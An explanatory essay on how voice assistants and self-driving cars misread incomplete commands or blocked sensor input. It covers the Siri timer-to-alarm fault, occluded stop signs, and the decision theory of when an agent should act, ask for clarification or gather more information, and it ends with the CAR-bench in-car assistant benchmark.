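# How vague commands and blocked sensors lead AI agents to misread a situation

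## Context, and two ways an agent misreads it

An agent is a system that takes in input, interprets it, chooses an action and carries it out. The voice assistant on a watch is an agent, and so is the software that drives a driverless car. Their input may be incomplete. People leave words out, microphones miss words, and a branch or a parked van can block part of a camera's view. The agent has to fill these gaps from context, which is information beyond the input that helps determine what the input means, such as the time, the place, earlier requests or the layout of a junction. If it fills a gap wrongly, an alarm may go off in the middle of the night, or a car may roll through a stop sign.

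### What counts as context

In *Understanding and Using Context*, Anind Dey (2001) defined context as "any information that can be used to characterise the situation of an entity", a definition that many researchers start from. An entity is a person, place or object that matters to the interaction between a user and an application, including the user and the application themselves. Earlier authors had either listed examples (location, nearby people, nearby objects) or offered synonyms like "environment". Dey objected that neither approach helps a designer decide whether a new kind of information counts as context.

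His own test case is an indoor electronic tour guide. The weather doesn't affect an indoor tour, so it is not context. The presence of companions is context, because the sites they visit may interest the user too. Under this definition, relevance determines what counts as context, and it changes with the task. The time of day, for example, matters for a seven o'clock wake-up call but not for a three-minute timer.

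Dey calls a system context-aware if it uses context to give the user relevant information or services. For an agent that acts, it helps to separate the ability to obtain relevant context from the ability to use it when interpreting input. An agent may have the fact that would clarify a command but fail to use it.

Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering 2.0*, carry Dey's definition over to agents built on language models. They write context as a union of sets:

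*C* = ⋃ *Char*(*e*), taken over every relevant entity *e*

where *Char*(*e*) is all the information that characterises the entity *e*. If someone types a request for documentation into a command-line assistant, the relevant entities include the user, the program, the folder the user is working in, the available tools and the stored history. Hua and colleagues also object that people now often use "context" for little more than the dialogue so far and the developer's standing instructions. The wider sense is the useful one for a car, which has no dialogue at all. The formula is less exact than it looks, though, because nothing in it tells an agent which entities are relevant, and that is the hard part.

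### Ambiguous, vague and underspecified

A command can leave its meaning open in several ways. "Wake me at seven" is ambiguous because it could mean morning or evening, and the speaker means only one of them. "Make it warmer" is vague because it has a single meaning but sets no exact temperature at which the room becomes warm enough. "Set a timer for 20" is underspecified because it leaves out the unit, which is needed to start the timer.

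Philosophers of language draw the same distinctions using ordinary words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats "bat" as ambiguous but not vague, "is bald" as vague but not ambiguous, and "one of my sisters", said by a speaker who has three, as underspecifying which sister is meant. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and Vagueness* locates ambiguity in the mapping between levels of representation, such as from a string of words to a meaning, and vagueness in the meaning of the term itself. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and a strict linguist might well call "seven" underspecified, because the word means the same thing at breakfast and at dinner. An agent can mostly ignore that dispute, because either way it has two candidate times and must choose one.

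Underspecified speech is also normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked or raw. The context supplies the missing detail, since a raw steak would be a mistake in a restaurant but not at a butcher's.

### What misinterpretation leaves out

Strictly, an agent misinterprets input when it receives all or part of that input and reads it wrongly. If its microphone is dead, the agent has no audio to misinterpret. Input that an attacker forges to fool the agent is not quite a case of misinterpretation either, because the attacker made it misleading on purpose.

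*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets similar boundaries for the car industry. It covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies," which are gaps in a system's specification or limits to its performance, rather than broken parts. It excludes faults in the electronics, which a separate series of standards covers, and cybersecurity threats. The standard uses "triggering condition" for the circumstance in a scene that sets off such a hazard. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, though the camera and the brakes may both be working properly.

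A branch in front of a stop sign is a triggering condition of this kind. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI gets confused* (2021), an article from a German research institute, lists graffiti on a speed-limit sign alongside such branches. Graffiti is a less clear case because it is vandalism, but the vandal rarely has a car's software in mind, so it makes sense to group it with the branches.

### A timer that became an alarm

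Voice assistants have traditionally worked in stages. Lea, Huang and colleagues, most of them at Apple, describe the usual sequence in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023). A wake word or a button opens the microphone. One model transcribes the speech while another, the endpointer, estimates whether the speaker has finished. A language-understanding model then works out what the user wants, and a decision component answers, carries out the command, reports that it did not understand, or asks a follow-up question, such as whether an alarm is for AM or PM.

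The language-understanding stage typically produces an intent, which is the type of action the system takes the command to request, and a set of slots, which are the details it must fill in. The survey *Recent Neural Methods on Slot Filling and Intent Classification* (2020) uses the example "I want to listen to Hey Jude by The Beatles", where the intent is to play music and the slots hold a song and an artist. In "Set a timer for three minutes", the intent is to set a timer and the one slot, duration, holds "three minutes".

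Words can go missing before any of this starts. For each slice of audio, the endpointer in Lea and colleagues' study estimates how likely it is that the utterance is complete, and the system stops listening once that likelihood passes a threshold. A lower threshold makes the assistant respond faster but cut off more speech, so designers choose roughly how many words to lose when they set it. The baseline threshold was set to cut off 3% of utterances from the general population, but it cut off 23.8% of utterances from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. A higher threshold, tuned on recordings of people who stutter mildly, reduced that to 4.9% but raised the median wait after the end of speech from 450 to 1,670 milliseconds.

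The case that shows best what a lost word can do dates from 2023 and concerns Siri, Apple's assistant. In May of that year Paul Kafasis described it on his blog, in One Foot Tsunami's *Timers vs. Alarms*. He had told his Apple Watch, "Set a timer for three minutes". The watch showed "Set a timer for three". Siri then replied, "Timers can't be set for a time of day", and reported that it had set an alarm for 3 AM instead. Stage by stage, the failure probably ran like this:

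1. Speech recognition: Kafasis spoke six words and the transcript held five. "Minutes" had gone.
2. Intent: the words "set a timer" survived, and with them the correct intent.
3. Slots: a timer needs a duration. A bare "three" could be three minutes, three hours or three o'clock, and the software filled the slot with a time of day.
4. Default: a timer cannot take a time of day. The software kept the doubtful slot value and replaced the sound intent with one that the value would fit, an alarm.
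5. Action: Siri created the alarm and left it switched on.

Steps 2 to 4 are inferred from Siri's reply, and Apple's code may order them differently. But the word "timer" must have reached the stage that composed the reply, because the reply explains why there would be no timer. The system therefore identified the right intent and then discarded it.

A month later, TidBITS's *Beware of Siri Creating Alarms Instead of Timers* reported the same fault with a different number. Its writer always used the command "Set a timer for 20 minutes". Siri occasionally dropped "minutes", interpreted "20" as 20:00 on the 24-hour clock and set an alarm for 8 p.m. MacRumors also described the pattern, citing reports from several users and giving an example in which "four minutes" became 4 a.m.

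All of these speakers were clear. "Set a timer for three minutes" names the function, the number and the unit. The system lost part of what was said somewhere between the microphone and the transcript, so the language-understanding stage received an underspecified command. Telling users to be more precise would not address this problem. Changing the word order did help, because "Start a 20-minute timer" puts the unit in the middle, where it is not lost if the ending is clipped. A commenter on the TidBITS article reported deliberately dropping the last word of such a phrase and still getting a 20-minute timer.

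The TidBITS writer's habits could also have settled the matter. The writer seldom set alarms, did so only on the phone, and had been giving the watch the same timer command all along. These habits are context by Dey's definition, but Siri kept setting alarms, whether or not it had access to that context.

Each failure caused two problems. The timer the user wanted never ran, so food could burn or a meeting could start without them. Hours later, an unwanted alarm went off, in Kafasis's case potentially at three in the morning. The delay makes the two problems hard to connect. The TidBITS writer had noticed both missed timers and stray alarms, but understood what was happening only after reading Kafasis's post. People who raise a wrist and talk without looking at the screen are the most at risk, and not having to look is much of the appeal of a voice assistant.

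These reports show that the fault existed and what users saw, but not how common it was. Some TidBITS readers had never encountered it. One remembered it from a couple of years earlier, even when the transcript showed every word, so a lost word may not be the whole explanation. Siri's behaviour has also changed since. In October 2023 a user complained of the opposite fault in a post on Apple's support forum, *iOS 17* (2023). After a software update, "set an alarm for 60 minutes" started a timer, where it had previously set an alarm for an hour later. Google's assistant has had reported faults too. Pinsky (2021), in *Loud and clear*, announced for Google, without describing a test, that its Assistant could now handle alarms and timers "nearly 100 percent accurately", but users have reported alarm faults since.

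Some assistants take no action when they are unsure what the user meant. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for elderly and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. When its confidence in the intent falls below a threshold, it gives a fallback response instead of acting. This happened in 6–7% of requests, sometimes because the recording was cut off. Of the 3,030 distinct utterances that the researchers labelled, fewer than 2% were unspecific or mixed several requests. This low share doesn't establish that incomplete commands are rare, because the log holds only the cases in which the software was unsure. A clipped command that the software confidently misread, as Siri apparently did, would not appear there.

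Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional reading becomes stored information, a plan or a request that the system is ready to execute. They distinguish deciding whether the speaker has stopped from deciding whether the evidence is good enough to act on. Siri's software committed to an alarm based on a sentence that asked for a timer. Xu and colleagues add that newer voice systems, which combine several of the old stages in one model, keep cues such as tone of voice but make it harder to find where a decision like this took place. A five-step trace depends on the separate stages of the older design.

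### A stop sign behind a branch

A self-driving car also works in stages. According to Fraunhofer IKS, the software combines data from cameras, other sensors and satellite positioning into a model of the surroundings, predicts what will happen next, and decides on that basis whether to brake, speed up or change lane. For a road sign, the stages are detection (is something there, and where?), classification (what is it?), tracking over several video frames, comparison with a map, and planning.

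Suppose a car approaches a junction at 25 mph and a branch hangs across part of the stop sign. The detector finds a patch of the image that resembles a stop sign and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software usually accepts a detection only if its score reaches a threshold. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which includes road tests with a real stop sign partly hidden by a person, uses a threshold of 0.75 and marks a stopping distance of 19 metres. This example uses the same two values, and the branch lowers the score to 0.74.

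At 0.76, the planner would receive a list of objects that includes a stop sign, and the car would brake. At 0.74, the software discards the detection, and the planner receives the same list it would get for a bare stretch of roadside. The list doesn't show that the detector came within a hundredth of reporting a sign. The information that there was quite possibly a stop sign is lost in the handover between the two components, even though both worked as designed.

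Removing the threshold would not help. *HALO* (2025), on driverless racing cars, describes the tradeoff for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. If the software accepts an object on too few laser points, it mistakes patches of ground for obstacles. If it requires too many, it can miss a real rival and finish an overtake too early. A middle value makes both errors rarer but rules out neither. With a low threshold for stop signs, cars would brake for signs that do not exist.

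Tracking is supposed to reduce these errors by linking detections from frame to frame, so that one bad frame does no damage, but it has thresholds of its own. *Motion-Aware Transformer for Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a general method for following objects in video, discards detections that score below 0.7. It keeps tracking an object it already follows until the object's score has stayed below 0.5 for 25 frames. Under rules like these, the software keeps tracking a sign for a while if the camera saw it clearly before the branch got in the way, but never starts tracking a sign that the branch covers from the start.

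The memory is short, too. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that loses an object after nine missed detections in a row; in its scenario, with a stopped car ahead, five further misses mean a crash. In the driving system that *ADPerf* (2025) examines, the tracking module treats an obstacle as gone once it has stayed undetected for more than a second. A car at 25 mph covers about 11 metres in that second, more than half of the 19 metres it needs to stop. Coming closer does not reliably restore the score either. In one of the road tests in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, at 10 mph, confidence in the sign began high and then collapsed. (The nine-miss and one-second rules are for cars and other obstacles. A stop sign is not going to drive away, so a designer could reasonably let its track live longer.)

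In a scene from *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026), an existing driving model, SparseDrive, stops representing a road user once another vehicle hides it completely, then plans a path that cuts across the hidden road user's actual course. The paper's own system keeps a hypothesis about the hidden road user and leaves more room. This is only one scene, chosen to illustrate the point, but the mechanism is the same as at the junction: the planner can't allow for something that an earlier stage has deleted.

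If the car's map lists a stop sign at this junction, the car can stop even if its camera has missed the sign. Fraunhofer IKS recommends this sort of cross-check between sources with different weaknesses. Context can also suggest that a detected sign is false. In the institute's example, a stop sign on a highway just after a speed limit of 120 is implausible, so the car should not brake for it. But the map won't list a temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning. If the camera misses that sign too, the planner treats the junction as an ordinary one and the car drives on.

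Besides missing a sign, the detector may mistake it for another, such as a speed limit, and the planner then receives a confident but false reading instead of none. Or the car may read the sign correctly and apply it to the wrong lane. A stop sign for a turning lane can stand so close to the through lane that the software assigns it there, and the car stops in moving traffic. The reverse error sends the car past a stop sign it read correctly. These errors need different fixes and tests. Lowering the detection threshold may recover a missed sign but won't assign a sign to the right lane, and a test that scores the detector on photographs of signs would count the wrong-lane case as a success.

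### Defaults that hide the gap

The watch and the car are both missing part of their input, and each agent acts on a default without detecting the gap. Siri treated a bare number as a clock time, and the car treats a place with no detection as having no object. Each default is reasonable in itself, because people do ask for alarms with a bare number and most stretches of roadside have no stop sign.

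These errors occur because uncertainty is lost before the stage that acts. In the car, the threshold discarded the score of 0.74. Siri did detect a problem, and its reply pointed out that timers don't take times of day. But it attributed the contradiction to the speaker, when a lost word was the more likely cause. One Foot Tsunami objected to this and suggested that Siri should have asked a clarifying question.

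Other systems retain uncertainty for longer. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a design for self-driving cars that flags a low-confidence detection as a possibly unknown object. A later stage then works out whether resolving the uncertainty would improve the plan. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), the robots detected nothing in 56.2% of their control cycles, and the controller did not treat those cycles as free space. When a detection lacked a usable confidence value, 89 times out of 973, the software kept the object and assumed the greatest uncertainty. In one scenario, the controller rejected every candidate move although its list of obstacles was empty. Rejecting every move may be right for a robot that can wait, but much less so for a car with traffic behind it or a watch whose owner only wants to set a timer.

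## Theory of when to act, ask or slow down

An agent with incomplete input can act on its best guess, ask someone what they meant, or hold back and gather more input. Decision theory compares these options by expected loss. For each option, the agent multiplies the loss from every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the lowest total. The figures in the timer and stop-sign examples below are invented for illustration, so it matters how much they can change before a different option becomes best.

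### Why the likeliest reading can be the wrong one to act on

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. He assumes that approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20, and refusing an honest one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a $2,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 3%, but a $20 payment only if it is above about 34%.

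With only two options, the comparison reduces to a single threshold. Let *F* be the extra cost of a false alarm and *M* the extra cost of a miss. The agent should treat the thing as present when its probability exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so a designer only has to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one missed stop sign. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half and the agent should choose the more likely reading. Elkan points out that standard learning methods, which are designed to maximize accuracy, use one half by default.

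The stop sign behind a branch, described earlier, scored 0.74 against a threshold of 0.75. If that score were a true probability and the car had only one look, a threshold of 0.75 would make sense only if braking for an imaginary sign were three times as bad as driving past a real one. Few people would choose those values on purpose. (A detector's score is not quite a probability, and a car gets many looks, so the comparison is rough.)

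### Working through "Set a timer for 20"

Suppose an assistant receives the words "Set a timer for 20". From the speaker's habits and the hour, it gives 20 minutes a probability of 0.9 and 20:00 a probability of 0.1. A wrong action costs 10, which covers the missed timer and the stray alarm. A question costs 0.5 for the bother, and a right action costs nothing. The expected costs are:

- Set the timer: 0.1 × 10 = 1.0
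- Set the alarm: 0.9 × 10 = 9.0
- Ask "20 minutes, or 8 p.m.?": 0.5

Asking is the better choice, even though the assistant would have been right nine times in ten without asking. With these losses, it should ask whenever its confidence in the likelier reading is below 95%, the point at which the expected loss from a mistake falls to 0.5.

Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer, before subtracting the price of the question, the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for agents built on language models as

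VoI(*q*) = *V*(after *q*) − *V*(now)

Here *V*(now) is the expected value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs. *V*(after *q*) is the expected value of the best action once the agent has the answer to question *q*, averaged over the answers the user might give. The agent asks the question with the highest value of information minus cost if that difference is above zero, and otherwise acts. In the timer example, the answer saves 1.0 and the cost of asking is 0.5, so the question has a net value of 0.5. A question that could not change the action has no value, even if the answer would tell the agent more about the speaker.

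A fixed confidence threshold does not account for what is at stake. Dong and colleagues compared guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, and deducted 0.05 per question in both tasks. In the medical task, their agent kept asking questions for several rounds after a threshold rule had stopped.

Now suppose the assistant sets the timer at once and announces "20 minutes, starting now". A speaker who meant 8 p.m. can object immediately, so a mistake causes a loss of only 2. Acting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is lower than the loss from asking.

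That saving depends on the speaker hearing the announcement. If the speaker catches a mistake with probability *h* and otherwise loses the full 10, acting is better than asking only when *h* is above 0.625. Kafasis noticed what Siri had announced, but the TidBITS writer was puzzled by stray alarms, so it isn't safe to assume that *h* is close to 1.

The microphone that lost "minutes" may also garble the reply to a question. If the assistant mishears the reply with probability *e* and acts on it, asking has an expected loss of 0.5 + 10*e*. That reaches 1.0 when *e* is 0.05, so above 5% it is no longer worth asking under the original losses. Above 10%, an apparent "8 p.m." is more likely to be a misheard "minutes" than a real request for an alarm. The assistant should then set the timer whatever it hears, so there is no point in asking.

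The same question could easily be worth asking one speaker but not another. The baseline system in Lea and colleagues' study cut off people who stutter far more often than the general population, although a reply that is cut off isn't always misread.

Context therefore affects how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applies this idea to LookOut, a late-1990s assistant that read email in Microsoft Outlook and offered to make appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something and compared it with two thresholds. It did nothing if the probability was below the lower threshold, asked the user if it was between the two, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was above the higher one.

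Each threshold lies where two neighbouring options have the same expected value, so it shifts when the value of an outcome changes. An unwanted appointment window is worse for someone concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. Someone in a hurry loses more if the software does nothing, which lowers it. Users could also set the two thresholds by hand, which is sensible because a designer knows little about how much an interruption disrupts a particular person.

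### When the detector reports nothing

A car approaching a junction can't ask anyone whether a stop sign is hidden from view, but it can apply the same arithmetic when its detector reports no sign. The prior, *p*, is the probability that there is a stop sign before taking the detector's result into account, and *m* is the probability that the detector misses a sign that is there. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the detector never reports a sign that isn't there.

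Silence can come about in two ways. Either there is a sign and the detector misses it, with probability *pm*, or there is no sign, with probability 1 − *p*. The posterior, the probability of a sign given the silence, is the share that the missed signs make up of the total:

P(sign | nothing detected) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 0.3 at a junction, and the detector misses 5% of signs in clear view and 36% of signs that are partly blocked. If running a sign is 20 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop when the probability of a sign is above 1/21, or about 0.048.

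| | Clear view | Blocked view |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Probability of a sign after silence | 0.021 | 0.134 |
| Expected cost of driving on | 0.42 | 2.67 |
| Expected cost of stopping | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The detector's output is the same in both columns, but the car should drive on when the view is clear and stop when it is blocked. Even with the view blocked, the odds are more than six to one that there is no sign, but the car should stop because missing a sign would be much worse than stopping unnecessarily.

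This result holds as long as running a sign is between about 6.5 and 47 times as bad as a needless stop. Below that range the car should drive on in both cases, and above it the car should stop in both. Someone who thinks a collision is thousands of times as bad as a needless stop may want a ratio near the top of the range or above it. But most run signs don't lead to a collision, and a car that brakes needlessly can cause one behind it.

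The prior matters at least as much. On an ordinary stretch of roadside, where *p* might be 0.01, a blocked view leaves the probability of a sign at only about 0.004, so the right default is to assume there is no sign when the detector reports none. That default is a mistake at a junction, so a car needs the road layout as well as the detector's output.

### Calibration

These calculations are only as accurate as the probabilities used in them. An agent is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten turn out as predicted. Suppose an assistant assigns 0.98 to the timer reading, but that reading is right only 90% of the time. The assistant calculates an expected loss of 0.2 from acting, so it acts without asking, and its actual loss averages 1.0. An underconfident assistant asks too often, which is annoying but wastes at most 0.5 each time with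 these values.

Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each clue as independent of the others, tends to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases in the right order. He suggests finding the decision threshold by experiment instead of relying on the probabilities as given.

Language models have similar trouble. Dong and colleagues found that the two models they tested were reasonably calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing diseases, where mistakes are more serious. In one series of tests, with the highest penalty per question, their method scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate probabilities, a rule that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty would not score worse on average than never asking. The result therefore suggests that the probability estimates were poor, though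 chance may have played a part.

Calibration on average is also not enough. Suppose something blocks the view at one junction in ten. The overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.081, and a car that applies this average everywhere puts the probability of a sign at 0.034 when it detects none. That is below the threshold of 0.048, so the car drives on even at the blocked junctions, where it should stop. Its probability is correct on average across all junctions, but it does not account for whether the view is blocked at a particular one.

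An agent also needs to adjust its probabilities when it moves to surroundings where the thing it looks for is rarer or more common. Elkan derives the correction from Bayes' rule. Suppose a calibrated detector was trained on images, half of which contained a stop sign, and it gives a probability of 0.74 that a patch of the scene contains one. At a junction where the prior probability of a stop sign is 0.3, the corrected probability is about 0.55. Both probabilities are more than ten times the 0.048 threshold at which the car should stop, yet the software in the earlier example discarded the detection.

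### Slowing down to look again

The examples so far involve a single choice. A car nearing a junction makes a series of choices, and slowing down now can give it a better view later. Researchers model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent cannot see the world's state directly, so it keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. After each action, it receives an observation and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. An action may change the world, reveal something about it, or do both. The agent aims to keep the expected loss low over the whole sequence, not just the next step.

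At the blocked junction, the probability of a sign is 0.134 after the detector's first look finds nothing. Suppose slowing down lets the car see past the branch while it still has room to stop, and that the second look has the clear-view miss rate of 5%. If the detector now finds a sign, the car correctly stops, which counts as no loss. If it finds nothing, the car drives on, with a remaining expected loss of 0.134 × 0.05 × 20, or about 0.13. Stopping straight away has an expected loss of 0.87. Slowing down is therefore the best of the three options as long as the loss from slowing down itself is less than about 0.73, nearly three quarters of the loss from a needless stop.

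A second look helps little, though, unless the view has changed. If the branch still covers the sign, the detector will probably miss it again for the same reason, so a second non-detection adds almost no evidence that the sign is absent.

### Rational clarification in practice

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this framework to assistants built on language models. In their paper, from September 2026, the hidden state includes what the user wants, and the user's messages are the observations. Exact planning is intractable, and existing solvers can't handle goals stated in ordinary language. Their method, REVOIR, therefore looks only one step ahead. In the question-answering experiments, each turn goes like this:

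1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities.
2. The model drafts five questions. For each question it simulates the user's reply under every hypothesis, updates the probabilities, and estimates how good the resulting answer would be.
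3. REVOIR also estimates the value of answering immediately. If the user can correct a wrong answer, this estimate includes what the correction would be worth.
4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now, after subtracting the cost of the words that the user must read and write. Messages are free up to a word budget, and the cost then rises with length.

Step 3 generalises the spoken confirmation in the timer example. Most earlier methods leave this step out because they assume that the conversation ends with the agent's answer.

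The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a second language model playing the user. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR reached a correctness score of 0.55 out of 1 after an average of 5.6 questions. A variant that asked questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not that improved the answer, asked up to nine and never passed 0.54. Answering immediately scored 0.49.

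The margins are narrow. An ordinary prompted agent scored 0.54 while asking 3.8 questions, and one that took a majority vote among 20 samples beat REVOIR with 0.56 but used more than three times as much computation.

REVOIR stood out more when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. It scored 0.56 to 0.57 with two to four clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, while the ordinary agent needed five for about the same score. REVOIR was also the only method that needed fewer clarifications in total than before. These results suggest that it mainly saves the user some effort and does little to improve the answer.

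REVOIR's advantage was larger in ADAPT, a simulated household where an agent cooks for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the person's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Without examples, it roughly matched an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

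More reasoning did not lead ordinary agents to ask more. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini, it asked for very few clarifications, apparently because it spent the extra effort on composing an answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite outscored every interactive method when it answered directly with some reasoning, because it covered several readings at once. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed actors from several versions of the film, and the scoring did not penalise long answers. An agent giving a written answer can therefore cover every reading instead of choosing one or asking. This works less well on a watch, where setting both a timer and an alarm guarantees that one of them will be unwanted.

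The users in the conversations were simulated. Nine people read logged conversations, and in 72 of 89 cases they agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory. But they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and six of those ten conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Because real people let some wrong answers through, an agent that acts first and relies on being corrected may do worse with them than it did in the simulation.

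The researchers also had the simulated user respond to a fifth of the clarification turns with unhelpful replies like "Just go with your best guess", and the main findings held. This is a milder test than the 5% limit in the timer example, because these replies only fail to inform the agent, whereas a misheard answer misleads it.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can decline a command when it should ask questions. Suppose a command leaves two details open, each a coin toss. The penalty is 10 for getting either or both wrong, 4 for declining the command, and 0.5 for each question. With no questions, the agent should decline, since acting would bring an average penalty of 7.5. After one answer, the average penalty for acting is still 5, so the agent should still decline, and one-step lookahead gives the first question no value. Yet asking both questions would settle both details for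 a total penalty of 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is short-sighted and leave longer lookahead to future work.

### If the true reading is not on the list

The timer calculation divides all the probability between two readings, but the speaker may have meant 20 seconds, or wanted to add 20 minutes to a timer that was already running. Those readings start with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by a factor based on the evidence. If the speaker meant one of them, the question "20 minutes, or 8 p.m.?" offers only wrong answers. Dong and colleagues fixed the possible actions and questions in advance, so their experiments could not reveal this failure.

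One remedy is to reserve some probability for readings the agent hasn't listed. If "something else" gets 0.05, that leaves 0.85 for the timer and 0.10 for the alarm. Setting the timer now then has an expected loss of 1.5. The two-way question has an expected loss of 0.5 plus 0.05 × 10, or 1.0, if the speaker has to pick one of the choices. An open question such as "20 what?" takes more effort to answer, say 0.7, but it also covers the unlisted readings, so its expected loss is the lowest. Records of how often users cancel or correct an action would give a rough idea of how much probability to reserve.

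REVOIR generates its hypotheses again at every turn, so a reply can add an interpretation that was missing at the start. This works only if the agent gets a reply. If all five hypotheses point to the same action, the agent assigns no value to asking and never gets the answer that would have suggested a sixth.

Horvitz's design principles help in that situation because they do not require the agent to know that it is wrong. He recommends making automated actions easy to cancel and, under uncertainty, "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Both principles limit the harm an unlisted reading can cause, which is probably enough for a kitchen timer, but they do not remove the objection. A car cannot cancel its entry into a junction once it is there, so the caution has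 to come before the action.

### Dourish's objection

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), Paul Dourish raises a deeper objection, about context itself. He argues that designers of context-aware systems assume four things: context is a form of information, they can define in advance what belongs to it, what counts as relevant stays the same from one occasion to the next, and context is separate from the activity it surrounds. Dey's definition is among those he has in mind.

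Dourish rejects all four. He argues that something becomes context only in relation to a particular activity, and that the people involved work out what is relevant as they go. Two people discussing a book may pay no attention to where they are sitting, but if one of them remarks that the place is too public, the location becomes the topic. Nobody could have specified in advance whether the location would be background or the topic.

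In the timer example, this means that the 0.9 probability can change with the assistant's own behavior. If an assistant always takes a bare number as minutes, its owner may learn to leave the unit out, which raises the probability. The TidBITS commenter who deliberately dropped the last word of the Siri command had adapted to the software in a similar way, and statistics from before that adaptation would misdescribe the later commands. *A Historical View of Context* (Chalmers, 2004) likewise treats a person's past use of their tools as part of their present context.

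The best reply to Dourish is that an agent can estimate expected cost from probabilities for the readings of one command on one occasion, and can revise those probabilities as the exchange goes on. It doesn't need the complete list of contextual features, valid for all occasions, that he rejects. A clarifying question is also a way for two parties to settle what is relevant. Dourish accepts that context remains critical for disambiguation, but he wants systems to support the process by which people establish it, for instance by displaying their own state so that users can interpret what they are doing. Kafasis's watch did this in a small way by showing him the transcript, which let him see that a word was missing.

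Bellotti and Edwards argue that technology can neither sense nor infer some human aspects of context, so designers can't build systems that simply act on people's behalf. This is a reason to have agents ask more often and to limit the harm their mistakes can do, but it doesn't show that weighing consequences is the wrong method.

The reply is weaker when a designer fixes the costs and the form of the question once for everyone, since those too can change with the occasion. It also depends on having a conversation. Dourish's objection mostly doesn't apply to a stop sign, because the law settles what the sign means before any driver arrives. But drivers at a four-way stop often settle who goes first with a wave of the hand, and a car that knows only the signs and the map misses that part of the context.

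## Experiments with ambiguous commands

Decision theory gives a rule for when an agent should ask, but real agents may not follow it. To see what they do, researchers write commands with a detail missing, decide in advance how an assistant should settle it, and count how often the assistant settles it that way. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) is a test of this kind for in-car assistants, built at BMW's research arm and Augsburg University.

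### A simulated car and a simulated driver

The language model under test plays the assistant. Of its 58 tools, 29 read something, such as the weather or the window positions, and 27 change something, such as the fan speed or the route. The assistant must also follow 19 written policies, one of which requires a weather check before the sunroof opens. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the driver. It follows a script, reveals what the driver wants bit by bit in text messages, and cannot see which tools the assistant uses.

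The original set has 240 tasks. The command is clear in 100 of them. Another 90 are impossible because the researchers removed a tool or a piece of data, and the assistant passes if it admits that it can't help. The other 50 are disambiguation tasks, which the researchers made by removing a detail from a clear command. For example, the driver wants the fastest route to Paris in the clear version of one task, but mentions only Paris in the ambiguous versions. If the car's stored preferences show that this driver always wants the fastest route, the assistant should look that up. If only the driver knows which route they want, the assistant should present the routes and ask.

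The assistant's instructions list what it should consult, in this order:

1. the written policies;
2. anything the driver has said explicitly;
3. the driver's stored preferences;
4. default rules, such as taking the fastest route on a trip with several stops;
5. the situation, so that "close the window fully" means the one window that is open;
6. the driver, through a clarifying question, if two or more valid options remain.

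Under its instructions, the assistant may not rank the remaining options and pick the most likely one. It also fails if it asks the driver to make a choice that it could have made from the car's data.

In one run, the simulated driver said, "Turn on the fan." GPT-5 looked for a stored preference, found none and set the fan to level 1. It was right to check for a preference first, but it should then have asked the driver which level to use.

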